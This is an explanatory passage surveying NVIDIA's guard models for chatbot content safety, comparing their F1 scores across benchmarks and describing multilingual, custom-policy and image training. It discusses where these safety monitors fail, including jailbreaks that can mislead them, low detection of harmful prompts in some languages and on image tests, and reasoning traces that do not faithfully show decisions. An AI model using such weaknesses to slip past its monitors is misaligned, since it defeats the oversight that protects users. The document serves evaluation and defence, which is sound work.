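NVIDIA released the guard model as Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B ContentSafety and later renamed it Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2. Companies can also get it as a packaged service, according to NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B ContentSafety NIM*. The release is probably the topic-following version of AegisGuard, because it has the same base model and LoRA rank, and NVIDIA lists about 8,000 topic-following samples in its training data alongside Aegis 2.0 and the refusals. NVIDIA warns that jailbreaks can mislead the released model.

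The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, also places NemoGuard between WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 8B. On seven sets of English prompts, the average F1 scores are 0.858 for WildGuard, 0.829 for NemoGuard and 0.794 for Llama Guard 3 8B. The order is the same for replies. This confirmation is only partly independent, because four of NemoGuard's scores match, to three decimal places, those of the topic-following version in the Aegis 2.0 paper. The scores in that paper are averages over three training runs, so the Qwen Team probably copied them.

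The Qwen report also shows a weakness that the four original tests didn't. On prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, NemoGuard had an F1 score of 0.752 and WildGuard 0.989. Because every prompt is harmful, false alarms are impossible, and the F1 scores imply that NemoGuard caught about 60% of the requests and WildGuard about 98%.

Scores for the same guard model can also vary a lot between reports. On ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts, the Qwen report gives NemoGuard 0.756. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025), from the game company Roblox, gives it 0.595. The Roblox team may have used different instructions or a different version. ToxicChat scores are also sensitive to small changes, because only about 7% of the 5,083 test prompts are toxic, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking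 guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. If a guard model catches 80% of the toxic prompts, about 200 extra false alarms among the roughly 4,700 harmless prompts would be enough to explain the gap.

Nandwana and colleagues also tested NemoGuard on 2,872 conversations that Roblox's policy experts had labelled under the company's own rules. The rules cover ordinary harms, but also asking for donations and sending users to other platforms, among other things. NemoGuard's F1 was 0.236. Flagging every reply would have scored about 0.47, so NemoGuard must have missed most of the violations. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 8B scored even lower, at 0.151 and 0.035, while GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 0.663.

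It is unclear whether NemoGuard's instructions included Roblox's categories. If they did, the result is strong evidence against the claim that it can adapt to any rules a developer writes. Otherwise, the result shows only that its standard categories fit Roblox poorly. *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to suspect a real limitation. They found that fine-tuned guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma rely too heavily on the policies they were trained on, even when developers supply new ones. They addressed this by varying the policies during training, which is close to the reasoning behind adding topic-following data. A model with 1 billion weights trained this way matched or beat existing guard models with 8 billion on unfamiliar policies.

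Smaller models have also outscored NemoGuard on standard tests. The guard model in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which has 0.8 billion weights, averages 0.836 on six English reply tests, compared with 0.781 for NemoGuard.

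## What NVIDIA's later guard models kept and changed

NVIDIA released four more guard models between August 2025 and June 2026. All four keep the Aegis 2.0 categories for standard use and train on data derived from Aegis 2.0. They address three weaknesses of the 2025 model: it worked poorly outside English, it was trained on a single list of harms, and it couldn't process images.

| Guard model | Released | Weights | Main change |
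|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Guard v3 | August 2025 | 8 billion | Nine languages |
| Content Safety Reasoning 4B | November 2025 | 4 billion | Rules that developers write |
| Nemotron 3 Content Safety | March 2026 | 4 billion | Images |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | June 2026 | 4 billion | Images and developers' rules |

Padmakumar is not an author of either research paper behind these models. Joshi and colleagues built Safety Guard v3, and Ghosh is the only Aegis 2.0 author among them. Three other Aegis 2.0 authors, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, wrote *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), the research behind the reasoning model. NVIDIA names no individuals on the model cards for Nemotron 3 and 3.5. Padmakumar may have contributed without credit, but the only documented link is the models' reuse of Aegis 2.0.

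### Languages other than English

Safety Guard V2, the released version of the 2025 guard model, was trained on English data. Joshi and colleagues tested it on the Aegis 2.0 test set in English and eight other languages. Its F1 on prompts was 0.863 in English but averaged 0.611 in the other languages, with a low of 0.500 in Japanese.

The untuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from which NVIDIA had built V2, did better than V2, averaging 0.776 across all nine languages compared with 0.639. Training on English samples seems to have made the model worse at judging prompts in other languages.

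Many of V2's errors were failures to detect harm. On MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages, V2 detected 92% of the English prompts but only 43% of the Arabic ones. Chatbots can also be less safe outside English. One small NVIDIA chatbot, with its reasoning switched off, gave safe replies to 97% of harmful English prompts and 36% of Hindi ones. V2 was therefore unreliable in some of the languages where a second check on a chatbot was most needed.

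Hiring annotators in every country would be expensive, so the team created the new data automatically, in a process called CultureGuard:

1. A language model separates samples that depend on a particular culture from generic ones. A question about how to rob a house is generic, while a request for a joke about Jewish people is cultural.
2. Mixtral 8x22B, an open language model that doesn't refuse such work, rewrites the cultural samples in English for the target culture. For India, the joke might become one about Sikhs. Four models then vote on whether the new version is safe, and the team keeps it only if the result matches the original label.
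3. Google Translate puts the samples into the target language.
4. The team translates each sample back into English and has V2 label it again. If the label has changed, the team discards the sample. Another language model removes poor translations.

The team also added translated jailbreaks, which brought the dataset to 386,661 samples. The cultural rewriting was uneven. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average, and Mixtral sometimes returned a sample unchanged.

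Safety Guard v3, trained on this data, averaged 0.842 across eight scores from multilingual tests, up from 0.642 for V2. Its English score on Aegis 2.0 prompts hardly changed. The table shows how the average rose as the team added each part of the process.

| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| English only (V2) | 0.642 |
| Translations, with basic filtering | 0.817 |
| Cultural adaptation added | 0.828 |
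| Jailbreaks added | 0.831 |
| Further quality filtering added (v3) | 0.842 |

Translation accounts for most of the gain. Cultural adaptation, the paper's central idea, adds only 0.011. On RTP-LX, a test of toxic prompts that people translated and labelled with local culture in mind, adaptation lowered the score from 0.904 to 0.899. The evidence that adaptation helps is weak, though it may still help with harms that these tests don't cover.

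The licensing problem also came up again with the closest competitor, PolyGuard-Qwen, which averaged 0.831. Joshi and colleagues point out that its training labels came from GPT-4o, which could make it unsuitable for commercial use. But they also used PolyGuard-Qwen as one of the four voting models, so GPT-4o's judgements indirectly influenced which samples v3 learned from.

A guard model doesn't need training data in every language it will be used in. In a test on 17 languages, training on four languages instead of two raised the average prompt score from 0.791 to 0.843. Increasing that from four to twelve languages added only 0.010.

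In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) translated samples from the v3 dataset into ten Indic languages and trained a model with 4 billion weights on two small GPUs. The project comes from L3Cube Labs in Pune, but it may not be fully independent of NVIDIA, because its last author, Raviraj Joshi, has the same name as the CultureGuard paper's first author.

IndicGuard beat Safety Guard v3 by about 0.056 F1 on average, though the comparison favours IndicGuard. Its training data came from the same source as the test, while v3 had trained on only one of the ten languages, Hindi. The results table also seems to contain an error, because for every language, v3's scores on replies are identical to four decimal places in the test settings with and without jailbreaks.

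Bramhecha and colleagues also report that IndicGuard flagged none of the safe prompts in XSTest, the test with many harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Their percentages fit 449 unsafe prompts and one safe prompt. If they scored the test that way, the result is based on a single prompt, and the 41% of "unsafe" prompts that IndicGuard let through probably include many harmless ones.

### Rules for particular fields

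Most tests of guard models use lists of harms that organisations drew up independently. In *PolyGuard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticise these lists as ad hoc, with no firm basis in published safety policies. They add that the same category can mean different things in different fields. On social media, a privacy violation might be posting a stranger's address, while in a personnel department it might be telling a manager about an employee's illness.

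This criticism partly applies to Aegis 2.0, whose authors did not work through the laws or professional codes of any field.

Kang and colleagues instead built a dataset from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, including law and finance. They extracted over 1,000 rules, then had language models write examples that broke each rule and similar examples that followed it. The dataset is unrelated to PolyGuard-Qwen, despite their similar names.

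Kang and colleagues tested 19 guard models, including two from NVIDIA's first Aegis project but not the Aegis 2.0 model. The stricter of the two, which treats ambiguous content as unsafe, had an F1 of 0.80 on personnel rules at one group of companies but 0.52 on legal rules. It caught only 36% of the legal violations, and the permissive version caught 16%. Guard models can do better on these legal rules, since a small one from IBM had an F1 of 0.80.

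Ghosh and colleagues addressed the limits of a fixed list differently, by training a guard model to follow whatever rules the developer supplies. They reported in 2025 that topic-following data improved scores on four new categories. The model card for v3, NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3 Overview* (2025), also allows developers to list hazards that were not in the model's training data, but gives no scores for this use.

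Sreedhar and colleagues tested the claim on two outside datasets. DynaGuardrail mostly adds prohibitions, such as a ban on tax advice. CoSApien includes rules that permit content a standard guard model would block, such as slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work. The table combines their results with NVIDIA's figures for its later models. The Nemotron 3.5 averages are calculated from its scores on individual policies.

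| Guard model | DynaGuardrail F1 | CoSApien F1 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, untuned | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Aegis 2.0 guard model | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Reasoning 4B, reasoning off | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning 4B, reasoning on | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Nemotron 3.5, reasoning off | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Nemotron 3.5, reasoning on | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

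The Aegis 2.0 model adapts much better than WildGuard, which supports its authors' claim, but it scored slightly below the untuned Llama model on CoSApien. The model may have learned to enforce extra prohibitions more readily than to set aside the usual ones.

### How a custom policy works

A developer using Content Safety Reasoning 4B puts the user's message, the chatbot's reply and the written policy into a single prompt. In an example from NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview*, the policy is for a chatbot that helps with computers and printers and must not give financial advice. A user who has just received help with a printer asks which stocks to buy. The guard model generates a couple of sentences explaining that the policy forbids investment advice, then labels the message "harmful", which here means only that it breaks the developer's rules.

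The explanation is called a reasoning trace. The developer can turn traces off, in which case the guard model gives only the labels.

NVIDIA trained the model on about 36,000 samples from Aegis 2.0 and the topic-following dataset, with traces written by larger language models. Long traces would delay the guard model's verdict, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In their experiments, Sreedhar and colleagues therefore produced short traces in two steps. A large model first explained why each label was correct, in about 300 tokens on average. It then condensed the explanation into one sentence of about 15 tokens, which they used to train the guard model.

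This cut the length of the trace by about 95%. Scores fell by at most 0.01 on standard tests but by about 0.02 on custom policies, which are the main reason to use reasoning. Even a short trace takes some time, since 15 tokens may be as long as the labels.

Traces also reduce the amount of training data a guard model needs. A model trained on 5,000 Aegis 2.0 samples with full traces averaged 0.841 on standard tests, compared with 0.846 for one trained on the whole set. A company could probably train a usable guard model with far fewer labelled conversations than NVIDIA collected.

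NVIDIA recommends the traces for debugging and auditing. They are useful for spotting a misread policy, but they are not a reliable record of how the guard model reached its decision. The large model already had the correct label when it generated the training traces, so the guard model learned from justifications of known answers.

Reasoning raised the released model's average F1 from 0.857 to 0.868 on custom policies but lowered it from 0.848 to 0.842 on standard tests. NVIDIA therefore suggests reasoning for complex or unfamiliar policies and the faster mode for standard ones. In its catalogue entry for the model, NVIDIA also warns that performance may drop on very specific policies, so a developer with detailed rules would need to test the model on their own examples.

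Nemotron 3.5 takes over the reasoning feature, but reasoning no longer improves the overall score on custom policies, which is the same with reasoning on or off and slightly below that of the specialised model. The effect varies widely between policies. In the CoSApien results, reasoning raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 for game development but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 for film production. Some of this variation may be noise if there are few examples for each policy, but NVIDIA's general advice to turn on reasoning for complex rules no longer has much support.

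### Text and images together

A text filter and a separate image filter could both miss a harmful request that combines text and an image. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a woman on a train and writes, "Find out where she lives." The photograph is harmless, and so is the sentence if it refers to a character in a novel, but together they are a request for help tracking down a stranger.

The language of a message can also change its meaning. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety 4B* (2026) gives the example of a swastika alongside a description of a celebration, which could be an ordinary religious message in an Indian language but incitement to hatred in German.

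Nemotron 3 handles such cases by examining the image, the user's text and the chatbot's reply together. It uses Gemma 3, a small Google model that accepts images. One part of the model converts the picture into numbers that the language part can process. The guard model gives one label to the text and image together and another to the reply, and it lists Aegis 2.0 categories if the developer wants them. The single label for text and image doesn't show which of them caused the problem. The model accepts only one image at a time.

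According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model*, the training set has about 86,000 samples. Annotators labelled prompts, images and replies, and the team generated extra samples where they had too few. The generated samples include safe requests with unsafe replies, which were rare in the human-labelled data. The Aegis 2.0 team had labelled all such requests unsafe.

Adding images hurt performance on text very little, even though Nemotron 3 and 3.5 have half as many weights as Safety Guard v3. The table shows F1 on prompts in several multilingual tests. The languages may differ slightly between models.

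| Test | V2 | v3 | Nemotron 3 | Nemotron 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MultiJail | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| XSafety | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Aya Red-teaming | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| PolyGuardPrompts | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

NVIDIA reports that Nemotron 3 averaged 84% accuracy on multimodal tests (those that include images), but the caption of the accompanying chart shows that "accuracy" here means the F1 score. The model card for the next version, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), lists accuracy and F1 separately.

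The difference matters on MM-SafetyBench, a test of harmful requests with images, where Nemotron 3.5 has an F1 of 0.71 but an accuracy of only 0.55. These scores are consistent with every test item being harmful, so the model probably missed 45% of the requests. It did much better on VLGuard, another image test, with an F1 of 0.90, so how well it judges images seems to depend heavily on the kind of request.

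Nemotron 3.5 also has an F1 of 0.97 on the culturally adapted prompts in a multilingual version of the Aegis test, but 0.82 on a broader part that includes generic prompts. The test comes from the same family as the v3 dataset on which Nemotron 3.5 trained, so the model had seen similar samples. This probably doesn't fully explain the higher score, because the culture-specific prompts seem to be easier in general. In Joshi and colleagues' results, PolyGuard-Qwen, which did not train on this dataset, scored 0.95 on the culture-specific prompts and 0.85 on the full test.

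A guard model for images must also let harmless pictures through. NVIDIA measured false alarms on three collections of ordinary questions about images, assuming all of them were safe. Nemotron 3.5 flagged 0.1% of questions about school science diagrams, 3% of university-level exam questions and 6% of questions about scanned documents.
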